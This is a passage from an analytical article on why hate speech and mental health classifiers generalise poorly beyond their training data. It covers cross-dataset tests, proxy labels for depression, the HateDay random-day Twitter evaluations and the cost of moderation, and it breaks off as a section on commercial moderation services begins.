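Arango and colleagues next trained both systems on the whole Waseem and Hovy dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a research competition. Its organisers had labelled the tweets for hate against immigrants and women, and 42% were hateful.

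| Test (macro-F1) | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, reproduced | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Same dataset, without leakage | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Same dataset, no shared authors, two classes | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| SemEval tweets, two classes | 0.475 | 0.472 |

Both systems missed about 87% of the hateful SemEval tweets. Their F1 on the hateful class was about 0.21, while a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.59.

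One system's score drops 20 points from the first row to the second, and the other's drops 15. These drops reflect a testing error that made the original scores too high even for more tweets from the same collection. The further drops from the second row to the last, about 26 and 32 points, reflect a failure to generalise. These figures are approximate because the task changed from three classes to two. The change should have made the task easier, since mistaking a racist tweet for a sexist one no longer counted as an error. The true loss may therefore be somewhat larger.

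On the other hand, SemEval tweets seem to be hard for any classifier. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, trained a newer language model on a mixture that included almost 10,000 tweets from the same competition, but it scored only 0.571 on the competition's official test tweets.

Agrawal and Awekar had already reported poor results on new data in their own paper. When they ran their Twitter-trained network on the other platforms without retraining, it detected 4% of the bullying on Formspring and 5% of the personal attacks on Wikipedia. Across all six training and test pairings of the three datasets, F1 on the abusive class ranged from 0.03 to 0.58.

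### Other detectors and other datasets

Gröndahl and colleagues found the same pattern a year before Arango and colleagues. They rebuilt several published detectors and tested them on four datasets, one from Wikipedia and three from Twitter. When they trained and tested four designs on the same dataset, the best and worst were never more than 7 points apart, although some were simple and others were neural networks. When they kept each detector's original training data but tested it on other datasets, macro-F1 fell from 0.70–0.86 to 0.11–0.51. They conclude that the data and the labelling criteria matter more than the model's design.

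Some of these losses come from labelling shift. One of the Twitter datasets separates hate speech from tweets that are merely offensive, for example because they contain swear words. Gröndahl and colleagues gave the offensive tweets to five detectors trained on other datasets, and four labelled 60% to 77% of them as hateful. The fifth labelled only 11% as hateful, but that was because over 40% of the words in a typical tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless posts.

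Wiegand and colleagues studied the side effects of searching for abusive posts by keyword or topic. The Waseem and Hovy dataset has many sexist tweets about female football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in it. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's macro-F1 on that dataset from 0.80 to 0.75.

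They then trained the same classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the others, after reducing all the labels to "abusive" and "not abusive". Each row of the table is a training dataset and each column is a test dataset. The figures in brackets are for training and testing on different parts of the same dataset.

| Trained on (macro-F1) | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar |
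|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | (0.88) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 0.85 | (0.87) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 0.72 | 0.73 | (0.83) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 | (0.72) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 | (0.80) | 0.55 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | (0.70) |

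Each column of the table uses the same test posts, so differences within a column come from the training data. In the Kumar column, the classifier scored 0.70 when trained on Kumar posts and 0.62 with the best training data from elsewhere. Kumar posts are hard to classify whatever the training data, and changing the dataset lowered the score by only 8 points. In the Waseem and Hovy column, the score fell 15 points, from 0.80 to 0.65. This is the largest gap in the table, which supports the view of Wiegand and colleagues that the high score came from quirks of the dataset.

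A change of platform doesn't always cause a large drop. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments from Kaggle scored less than 2 points lower on the Founta tweets than one trained on Founta itself. When the same model was trained on Founta and tested on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, it lost about 16 points, even though both datasets come from Twitter.

Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to sampling. The Kaggle, Founta and Razavi datasets began as random samples, with abusive posts added afterwards, while the other three came from searches by keyword or topic. But differences in wording could also explain the result. At least 65% of the abusive posts in Kaggle, Founta and Razavi contain an openly abusive word, compared with 33% to 51% in the other three. Swear words vary little between datasets, so a classifier that relies on them should work well on other datasets.

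The size of a drop also depends on the classifier. Wiegand and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.61 when they trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and tested on Wikipedia comments. Gröndahl and colleagues got 0.14 and 0.23 for two neural networks on a closely related set of Wikipedia comments. A classifier that always answered "not an attack" would have scored about 0.47 on that set, so the networks must have flagged many ordinary comments. Newer models still have this problem, and in a 2026 comparison, trained classifiers lost up to 54 points between datasets.

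### What helped, and by how much

Arango and colleagues tried to repair the Waseem and Hovy dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class and added 1,430 hateful tweets from another collection. The new training set was half the size of the old one, but both systems did better on the SemEval tweets. Macro-F1 rose from 0.475 to 0.516 for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and from 0.472 to 0.541 for Agrawal and Awekar's. F1 on the hateful class rose much more, from about 0.21 for both to 0.53 and 0.62.

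The larger gains overstate how much the systems improved. They found many more hateful tweets because they flagged far more tweets of every kind, including 58% and 67% of the harmless ones. Precision fell to 45% and 48%, barely above the 42% that random flagging would achieve. A likely reason for the extra flagging is that the share of hateful tweets in the training data had risen from 32% to 42%, so the wider range of authors can't alone explain the gain.

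The repaired dataset also has a new flaw. All the tweets from the added collection are hateful, so a classifier can do well on the repaired dataset by learning to recognise that collection. This may be why both systems scored over 0.75 on it, even with no shared authors, and much lower on SemEval.

The mix of classes matters in other studies too. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) trained and tested models across several datasets and found that adding more harmless posts to a training set to make it more realistic may make the model generalise worse.

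Advice to dataset makers has moved away from collecting posts by keyword. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, recommends starting from a random sample, limiting how many posts each user contributes and training on more than one dataset.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados ran the largest of these tests of combined training data. They merged 13 datasets into a mixture of 83,230 tweets and trained four language models on the mixture and, separately, on individual datasets. They averaged each model's macro-F1 over the test sets of 12 of the datasets. BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets, averaged 0.583 when trained on the best single dataset and 0.701 when trained on the mixture. When they cut the mixture to the size of that single dataset, BERTweet still averaged 0.686, so most of the gain came from variety rather than quantity. TimeLMs, another Twitter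 model, averaged 0.610 with the best single dataset, 0.707 with the full mixture and 0.640 with the reduced mixture, so quantity mattered more.

The mixture included training tweets from all 12 datasets, so a model trained on it had already seen tweets from the same dataset as each test. Most of this gain therefore doesn't show that the models handled unfamiliar data better. About 80% of BERTweet's gain came from three of the 12 tests, on which the model trained on a single dataset had done badly.

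Antypas and Camacho-Collados also built one test set that was new to every model. They used keywords to find tweets from International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022, and labelled them by hand. Training on the full mixture beat training on the best single dataset by only 0 to 4 points, depending on the model. Training on the cut-down mixtures beat training on the full one by 7 to 22 points across all four models. Such a large gain from training on fewer tweets would be surprising, so scores on this test set may be unstable. The test also can't show how the models would do on a random sample of Twitter, because the researchers chose the tweets by keyword.

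## Depression classifiers whose training labels stood in for a diagnosis

An annotator can decide whether a post fits a definition of hate speech by reading it, but diagnosing depression requires a clinician to interview and examine the writer. Few researchers have access to thousands of patients, so most use proxy labels, which are things people do online that suggest a diagnosis, such as writing "I was diagnosed with depression". Models trained on these labels score well on other people with the same kind of label. In the best test on real patients, which concerned schizophrenia rather than depression, two such models did no better than chance and a third did worse.

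### How people get a label without seeing a clinician

The most common labeling method is to search for posts in which people announce a diagnosis, then collect everything else those people have posted. Another is to use membership of a support forum as the label. For example, *Mental Health Pandemic during the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2022) used 42,614 posts from the Reddit forum r/depression as examples of depression and 42,614 from r/NoStupidQuestions as examples of its absence.

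Three Reddit datasets come up repeatedly in this research. The table gives their rules as described in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and their sizes from *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022).

| Dataset | Who counts as depressed | Who serves as a control | Posts left out | Depressed users / controls |
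|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSDD | People who reported a diagnosis, checked by annotators | People who post in similar forums | All posts in mental health forums or with depression-related terms | About 9,000 / 107,000 |
| eRisk | People who reported a diagnosis | People active in r/depression without a reported diagnosis | The post that reports the diagnosis | 214 / 1,493 |
| Topic-Restricted Text (TRT) | People who started a thread in r/depression | People who started a thread in r/AskReddit | All posts in mental health forums | 6,805 / 57,155 |

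None of these datasets would count a man as depressed if he were in treatment for depression but only ever posted about cycling. TRT would count a woman as depressed if she had once asked r/depression how to help her brother. More careful annotators couldn't correct either label, because the posts don't show whether the person has depression. This is an extreme form of labelling shift. When a model is trained on such data and tested on patients, the training and test labels measure different things, even though both are called "depression".

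### What a model can learn instead of depression

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on TRT and looked at which words it relied on. "Askreddit" and "redditors" were among the strongest signs that somebody was a control. These words identify the forum that the controls came from and have nothing to do with mental health. They are little help in RSDD, where both groups post in similar forums, and the classifier's AUC there was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

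Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023), in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, note another shortcut: models tend to pick up direct discussion of mental health more than subtle signs of symptoms. This matters for tracking depression over time. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) cites a study that ran a classifier on general Reddit posts and estimated that depression had risen by over 50% after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A classifier that responds to talk about mental health would show a rise if people only discussed the subject more.

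Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers across several platforms. They report that performance dropped substantially between platforms, and that several confounding factors can lead researchers to overestimate how well a classifier works. Their code page lists two Twitter datasets and three Reddit ones, including RSDD and TRT, that the project "evaluates (or plans to evaluate)".

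According to Nguyen and colleagues, Harrigian and colleagues investigated factors including sample size, class balance, differences in time period and self-disclosure. Time period can mislead a model if, say, most of the depressed users' posts are from 2013 and most of the controls' are from 2016. The model could then tell the groups apart by the news they mention. Self-disclosure can mislead it because people who announce a diagnosis publicly may write differently from those who keep it private.

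### Three stand-in labels tested on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained three models, each on a group of Twitter users with a different stand-in label for schizophrenia. The first group followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers. The second had reported a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read each person's report along with the ten tweets before and after it, and kept only the people whose reports seemed genuine. The controls were Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and followers who had never mentioned schizophrenia.

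The researchers also recruited 88 patients with clinical diagnoses and 55 healthy volunteers, who shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. They trained a fourth model on 80% of these people and tested all four models on the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers. The third column of the table gives each model's AUC in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold out part of the training group for testing.

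| Training group | People with the label / controls | AUC within the training group | AUC on the patient test | Patients detected | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| People who reported a diagnosis | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| People whose reports psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
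| Patients | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

The model with the best score on its own data had the worst score on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means that it usually gave healthy people higher scores than patients. Words such as "illness", "stigma" and "thanks" counted towards schizophrenia, while swear words counted against it. But the patients seldom wrote about mental health, and the model missed one who swore a lot. It had probably learned to recognise people who take part in public conversations about mental health, since followers of a support organisation also include caregivers, professionals and charities.

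With so few people in the test, random scores would give an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of cases. The AUCs of the two self-report models, 0.38 and 0.51, are therefore consistent with guessing and with each other. The evidence is weak for Ernala and colleagues' conclusion that the psychiatrists' check produced the best of the three stand-in labels. The model trained on the checked reports detected three more patients than the one trained on unchecked reports, and flagged one more healthy person. Its F1 of 0.70 seems good only because most people in the test were patients. Flagging everybody would have given an F1 of 0.82, higher than any of the four models achieved.

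The labels may not be the only reason for the failure. The stand-in data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook, and the patients' accounts were mostly private. Ernala and colleagues measured how similar the language was on the two platforms, on a scale where 1 is identical. They got 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, and treated the platforms as equivalent. But when a similar measure gave 0.907 between the support organisation's followers and the patients, they took it as a sign of a mismatch. These comparisons therefore can't rule out that the change of platform contributed to the failure.

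Platform differences could also have helped the model trained on patients, because 83% of the patients shared Facebook data, compared with 58% of the volunteers. A program that labelled every Facebook user a patient and every Twitter user healthy would have an AUC of about 0.62 on the whole group. Some of the model's 0.82 could come from this difference.

### Basing predictions on a clinical questionnaire

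Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep models from using shortcuts by restricting the models' input. They used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for depression. Respondents report how often they have had each of nine kinds of symptom, such as fatigue or trouble sleeping.

Their system has two stages. In the first, nine classifiers, one per symptom, score every post. To train them, the researchers searched for phrases like "can't sleep", mostly in mental health forums, and used rules to discard posts that were hypothetical, cheerful or about somebody else. The second stage uses the nine scores for each of a user's first 400 posts to predict whether the user is depressed. Its input doesn't include the words, so it can't learn that "askreddit" marks a control user. For comparison, the researchers trained a BERT-based model without this restriction.

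| Trained on | Tested on | AUC: BERT | AUC: nine symptoms | F1: BERT | F1: nine symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
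| eRisk | TRT | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

BERT did better than the symptom model whenever the training and test users came from the same dataset. Across the six tests on a different dataset, the symptom model averaged an F1 of 0.43 and BERT 0.36. This modest gain was largest for models trained on TRT, where the choice of controls offered an easy shortcut, and absent for those trained on RSDD, whose makers had already matched the controls and removed posts about depression. A second version of the symptom model, which passes on more detail about each symptom, did a little better than BERT even when trained on RSDD.

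Other causes partly explain two of BERT's lowest scores. When trained on TRT, BERT had an F1 of 0.82 on TRT and 0.22 on RSDD, but it reached only 0.53 on RSDD when trained on RSDD itself. About half of the fall therefore comes from RSDD being harder. On eRisk, the BERT model trained on TRT had an F1 of only 0.15, but its AUC of 0.84 was almost the same as the symptom model's. It ranked users about as well as the symptom model did, but its threshold for labeling a user as depressed was badly placed.

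The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who added to the symptom model a tenth score that could learn anything useful from the posts. For the model trained on TRT, this raised F1 on TRT from 0.64 to 0.79 but lowered it on RSDD from 0.35 to 0.21, so what the tenth score learned was useful only within TRT.

It is less clear that a model needs clinical symptoms to generalise better. Zhang and colleagues used another questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory, to select the 16 posts by each user that most resembled one of its 21 symptoms or a direct statement such as "I feel depressed". They gave only those posts to a BERT-based model, which had an average AUC of 0.80 across the same three datasets, compared with 0.70 for the word-based classifier. But using only three direct statements to select the posts gave 0.790, and using only the 21 symptoms gave 0.791. Some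 of the gain may also come from BERT and not from the choice of posts, because the word-based classifier was a much weaker kind of model.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that their models will probably fail on other sources, such as clinical notes, and that there are "no accuracy guarantees even within social media data". They intend the models to assist clinicians, not replace them. The tests show that symptom scores carry over from one stand-in label to another, but even better results on these datasets wouldn't show how well the scores identify patients, because none of the users' labels came from a completed PHQ-9 or a clinical interview.

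Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training classifiers only on posts from before each user's diagnosis, when the user had less reason to discuss it, and testing them on people whose labels came from a survey. Many types of classifier did better with this training data. The survey labels still aren't diagnoses, but they don't depend on what people chose to post.

### Where labels come from now

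Some newer datasets involve clinicians directly. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist labelled Reddit posts sentence by sentence for the nine symptoms of depression in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. These labels give a professional's view of what each sentence expresses, but they don't establish whether the writer is ill. To judge that, a clinician would also want the person's history and an interview.

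*Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 collections of text from other sources, including interviews, medical records and essays. Many have labels from clinicians who used the DSM or a standard rating scale. Others rely on questionnaires that people fill in themselves, which are cheaper, but people may misremember or try to make a good impression. A few, mostly from online forums, still use self-disclosure, and the makers of one Thai dataset labelled posts by searching for keywords. Most of the papers don't explain the choice of instrument.

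Datasets with better labels usually cover fewer people and are harder to access. In the review, a set of clinical interviews labelled with a clinician's rating scale and the PHQ-9 has 78 entries, while a forum dataset labelled by self-disclosure has 267,964. Several clinical datasets in Chinese are public, but Puspo and colleagues found no public ones in English. Checking an English depression classifier against real diagnoses therefore requires recruiting patients or getting access to restricted records.

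## HateDay: hate speech models tested on a random day of Twitter

Arango and colleagues tested hate speech detectors on tweets of which 42% were hateful. A platform using such a detector has to score everything people post, and nearly all of it is harmless. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested popular hate speech models on a random sample of one day's tweets. The models' average precision was 87.2% on constructed test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Because hate is so rare on Twitter, much of this fall would have happened even if the models had separated hateful posts from harmless ones equally well in all three tests.

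### The random day

The dataset contains 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, divided into twelve samples of 20,000. Eight samples each cover one language: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The other four each cover a country where people tweet mainly in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. For each hateful tweet, they also recorded the group targeted.

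HateDay uses tweets sampled at random rather than found by keyword, so the share that are hateful, about 0.7%, is an estimate for all of Twitter that day. The sample can also include kinds of hate that researchers wouldn't have thought to search for.

Each sample contained only 31 to 430 hateful tweets, which makes the recall estimates imprecise. If a model detects half of 31 hateful tweets, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about 18 percentage points either way. With 430, it is about 5 points. Small differences between languages are therefore weak evidence that a model works better in one than in another.

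Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective API (Google's comment-scoring service), two small language models, and the most downloaded hate speech models on Hugging Face for each language. Someone without their own labelled data would probably pick one of these.

### Three kinds of test

The constructed sentences came from *HateCheck*, a test suite that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built to find specific weaknesses that a single score on held-out posts can hide. The suite has 29 tests, each a group of short handwritten sentences for one kind of content, such as hate that contains a slur. The researchers chose the tests by reviewing earlier studies and interviewing people from civil society groups.

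Some of the tests contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". Other harmless sentences quote a hateful remark in order to object to it. A model that reacts to single words will get these sentences wrong. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out slurs that a group has reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

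HateCheck shows which kinds of sentences a model gets wrong, but not how often people post them. Its sentences are also clearer than many real tweets, since the harmless ones are meant to be unambiguously harmless.

The second kind of test used posts from existing academic hate speech datasets, and the third used the random tweets. The table also shows the score for random guessing, which for average precision is roughly the share of hateful posts.

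| Test set | Average precision of random scores | Average precision of the models |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | About 70% | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | Depends on the dataset, often tens of percent | 40% |
| Random day of Twitter | About 0.7% | 9.4% |

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

The models' average precision on HateCheck was 87.2%, but random scores would get about 70% because about seven in ten HateCheck sentences are hateful. On the random tweets it was only 9.4%, but that is about 13 times what random scores would get. The academic result is the hardest to interpret because the share of hateful tweets varies between datasets. An average precision of 40% would be no better than chance on a set like the one Arango and colleagues used, with 42% hateful tweets, but four times better than chance on a set with 10%.

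Dividing by the random score isn't a fair comparison either, because 70% of the sentences in HateCheck are hateful, so no model can score more than about 1.4 times the random score there. A better check is to hold recall and the false positive rate fixed and calculate how precision changes with prevalence. A model with a precision of 87.2% at some threshold on HateCheck would have a precision of about 2% at a prevalence of 0.7%. A precision of 40% on an academic dataset with 10% hateful posts would fall to about 4% at the same prevalence.

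The 2% and 4% figures come from converting precision at one threshold, while average precision covers all thresholds. At strict thresholds, where a model makes almost no false alarms, precision falls less as hate becomes rarer. Converted average precision would therefore be somewhat higher, and could well be near the models' actual 9.4%.

So the three scores don't show that the models were worse at recognising hate on Twitter than in the other tests. Comparing AUC would be a better test of that, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. Tonneau and colleagues are still right that academic tests greatly overestimate how well these models would work on a real platform. Someone who deletes every flagged tweet will delete a lot of harmless ones, whether the cause is the rarity of hateful tweets or a weakness in the model.

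### What the models mistook for hate

Among harmless tweets, the models mainly gave high scores to those that were offensive but not hateful. Prevalence doesn't explain why these tweets in particular scored high. For example, "Shut up, you absolute moron" is rude but doesn't attack anyone for their religion, race or sex. Most of the detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

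Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, using an enlarged version of the dataset with 540,000 tweets. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores in each language, on average 38% were offensive but not hateful. In many languages, such tweets outnumbered the hateful ones.

This is partly a text shift. Insults and swearing are much more common than hate on Twitter, but a dataset built by searching for hate may contain too few of them for a model to learn to tell them apart from hate.

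Many of the other false alarms were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it. HateCheck tests for this, but models that scored high on it still made these errors on real tweets. Other tweets would be hateful only in a certain context, or with a small change in spelling. Both the models and the annotators saw only the text of each tweet, without the conversation around it. Without that context, for example, "They should all go back" could be about immigrants or about a batch of faulty phones. In the language samples of the enlarged dataset, 57% of the tweets were replies.

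Models also lose accuracy because people on Twitter often attack groups that academic datasets don't focus on. The enlarged dataset includes violent tweets against Tutsis, Greeks and indigenous people, and a model trained on few attacks against a group may not recognise new ones. In the 2024 study, Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate in academic datasets with those on the random day. Models performed better when the targets matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of training data had no significant correlation with performance.

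This suggests that more data of the same kind would help less than data about the right targets, but the evidence is weak. If the comparison covers the eight languages, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.12 to 0.95. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so the amount of data could matter quite a lot even if its correlation is not significant. The languages also differ in other ways, such as how carefully researchers labelled the academic datasets.

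### New labels and a lower estimate of hate

The 2026 study used data from the same day, taken from a collection of 375 million tweets and retweets that another team had downloaded about ten minutes after people posted them. For each language and country, the researchers drew a random sample of 30,000 tweets. They drew another 15,000 weighted by engagement, so that tweets with more likes, replies and reposts were more likely to be selected.

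HateDay estimates the prevalence of hateful tweets at 0.29%, less than half the 0.7% from the first study. Averaging over different samples doesn't explain the gap, because the share is just under 0.3% both across the eight random language samples (706 hateful tweets out of 240,000) and across the four country samples (329 out of 120,000).

The estimate is lower partly because it uses a narrower definition of hate. The documentation of the updated *HateDay* dataset lists two labels for hate. The broader one includes political hate, such as attacks on a party's supporters. The narrower one, used for the 0.29% estimate, follows Twitter's policy at the time, which didn't cover political hate.

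The researchers also checked the labels more carefully. The annotators discussed tweets on which all three disagreed. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator marked as hateful, and corrected the label where necessary. An earlier version of the paper put the prevalence at 0.42%, which doesn't match its count of 706 tweets. The paper doesn't say whether 0.42% was the share under the broader label. If it was, the more careful checking explains more of the fall from 0.7% than the change of definition does.

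The checking removed some hate labels but also kept others that a simple majority vote would have rejected. In one analysis of 423 tweets with a final label of hateful, 169 (40%) had originally received a hateful label from only one annotator. The checking makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that one person made the final decision on what counts as hate in eight languages.

The annotators may also have missed some hateful tweets, since it is easy to overlook one while reading thousands of harmless ones. The first author would not have caught these, having reviewed only the tweets that somebody had marked. To guard against such misses, the researchers hid four known examples, two of them hateful, in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if the annotator missed any.

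### Perspective API and GPT-5.1 on random tweets

In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five downloadable models per language or country, along with Perspective API. They used Perspective's score for "identity attack", the closest match to their definition of hate. The table gives the best result for each of the eight languages, which in every case came from Perspective.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision | Multiple of the random score |
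|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 | About 50 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | About 90 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | About 200 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 | About 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | About 60 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | About 30 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | About 65 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | About 4 |

Perspective also came first in three of the four country samples. All the models in a sample scored the same tweets, so differences in the prevalence of hate speech can't explain its lead. But in some places there were few models to compare it with. The researchers found only one downloadable model each for Indonesian, Portuguese and Turkish, and none for Kenya. In the United States sample, a downloadable academic model did best, with an average precision of only 0.07.

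Tonneau and colleagues describe performance as particularly poor outside European languages. The last column is a fairer comparison than the raw scores, because precision this low rises and falls roughly in proportion to the share of tweets that are hateful. It supports their claim for Turkish and, less clearly, for Arabic. The low Indonesian score is mostly due to the rarity of hateful tweets in that language, since Perspective improved on random scores by about as much in Indonesian as in English. The last column is still imprecise for Portuguese and Indonesian, which had fewer than 40 hateful tweets each.

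The scores in the table average 0.15, higher than the 0.094 from the first study, although hate is rarer under the new labels. Cleaner labels could explain this, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the annotators mislabeled the tweet. Dropping political hate may also have raised the scores, since a score for identity attacks isn't designed to detect attacks on political opponents.

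None of the models worked well enough to delete tweets automatically. For each language, Tonneau and colleagues tried every possible threshold on the best model's scores, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall.

At a prevalence of 0.29%, a model with 80% precision and 80% recall could wrongly flag only about one in 1,700 non-hateful tweets. Few human readers could do that. In the analysis of annotator votes, the average annotator marked about 61% of the 423 hateful tweets as hateful. Annotators' true recall is lower, because the 423 don't include hateful tweets that all three annotators missed.

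GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech and asked it to answer 1 or 0 for each tweet. It detected a high share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision.

Some of GPT-5.1's false alarms may come from its prompt. The annotators looked for tweets that directly attack a protected group or encourage violence against it. The prompt also listed praise for hateful leaders and "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as common features of hate speech, so a model that followed it could flag tweets that didn't meet the annotators' definition. The researchers reported results for only one prompt, and because GPT-5.1 gave no scores, they couldn't make it flag fewer tweets by raising a threshold. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

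### Sorting tweets for people to read

A model that is too unreliable to delete tweets can still rank them usefully. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores.

In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, an average of 88 were hateful. The top 3.2% is 960 tweets, of which about 44 would be hateful. A platform that deleted all 960 would remove 916 harmless tweets, a precision of less than 5%. If moderators instead read the 960 tweets and deleted only the hateful ones, no harmless tweets would be lost, provided that the moderators judged correctly. At 100 tweets an hour, this would take about ten hours, compared with about 150 hours to find 44 hateful tweets by reading at random.

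The scores are therefore bad for deleting tweets automatically but good for sorting them. Automatic deletion requires a threshold above which nearly every tweet is hateful. Sorting only requires that hateful tweets tend to score higher than other tweets, which AUC measures. The 3.2% summarizes results across languages, though, and sorting is probably much less useful in Turkish, where average precision was only four times that of a random order.

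Tonneau and colleagues simulated the cost of this kind of review for all of Twitter in the eight languages. In their main scenario, three moderators review each tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour, and wages start from $20 an hour in the United States and are lower in countries where living costs less. The cheapest scenario has one moderator per tweet, reading 200 an hour. They express costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

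| Goal | Moderators, main scenario | Cost, main scenario | Cost, cheapest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% | 2.8% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 | 7.9% | 1.3% |

The second goal requires less human review because few hateful tweets attract much attention. About 67% had no likes, replies or reposts in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. For this goal, the simulation ranks tweets by both hate score and early engagement, so moderators see the popular ones first.

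An earlier version of the paper estimated the cost of the second goal at 2.9% of revenue and concluded that this was below the maximum fines for failing to moderate (6% of global revenue in the European Union and 10% in the United Kingdom). The revised estimate of 7.9% is above the EU maximum, but it covers all eight languages worldwide, including several that are expensive to moderate because the models do badly in them. For English alone, the cost is 1.3% of revenue.

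The simulation is probably too optimistic about the second goal. It ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and counts that same engagement as prevented, even though it would have happened before a moderator saw the tweet. The real benefit depends on how well early engagement predicts later engagement, which the researchers had no data to test.

The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read. Of the 423 hateful tweets with known votes, at least two of the three annotators had marked 254 as hateful. Three moderators who decided by majority and judged as these annotators did would therefore have removed only 60% of them. Agreement may be better on the tweets with the highest scores, but reaching 80% would probably take more moderators than the simulation suggests. Some tweets would remain disputed however many moderators read them.

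## Five commercial moderation services and the closing of Perspective API

Many websites use a company's moderation service instead of running their own hate speech model. These services score each comment for categories such as "insult" or "hate". In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of them, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. Accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. Amazon's service correctly classified 92.2% of the comments in one dataset and 70.4% of the statements in another. Perspective's accuracy on the same datasets was 87.8% and 61.6%.

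### The test and what the companies disclosed

Hartmann and colleagues sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets in English.

| Dataset | Contents | Texts tested |
|---|---|---|
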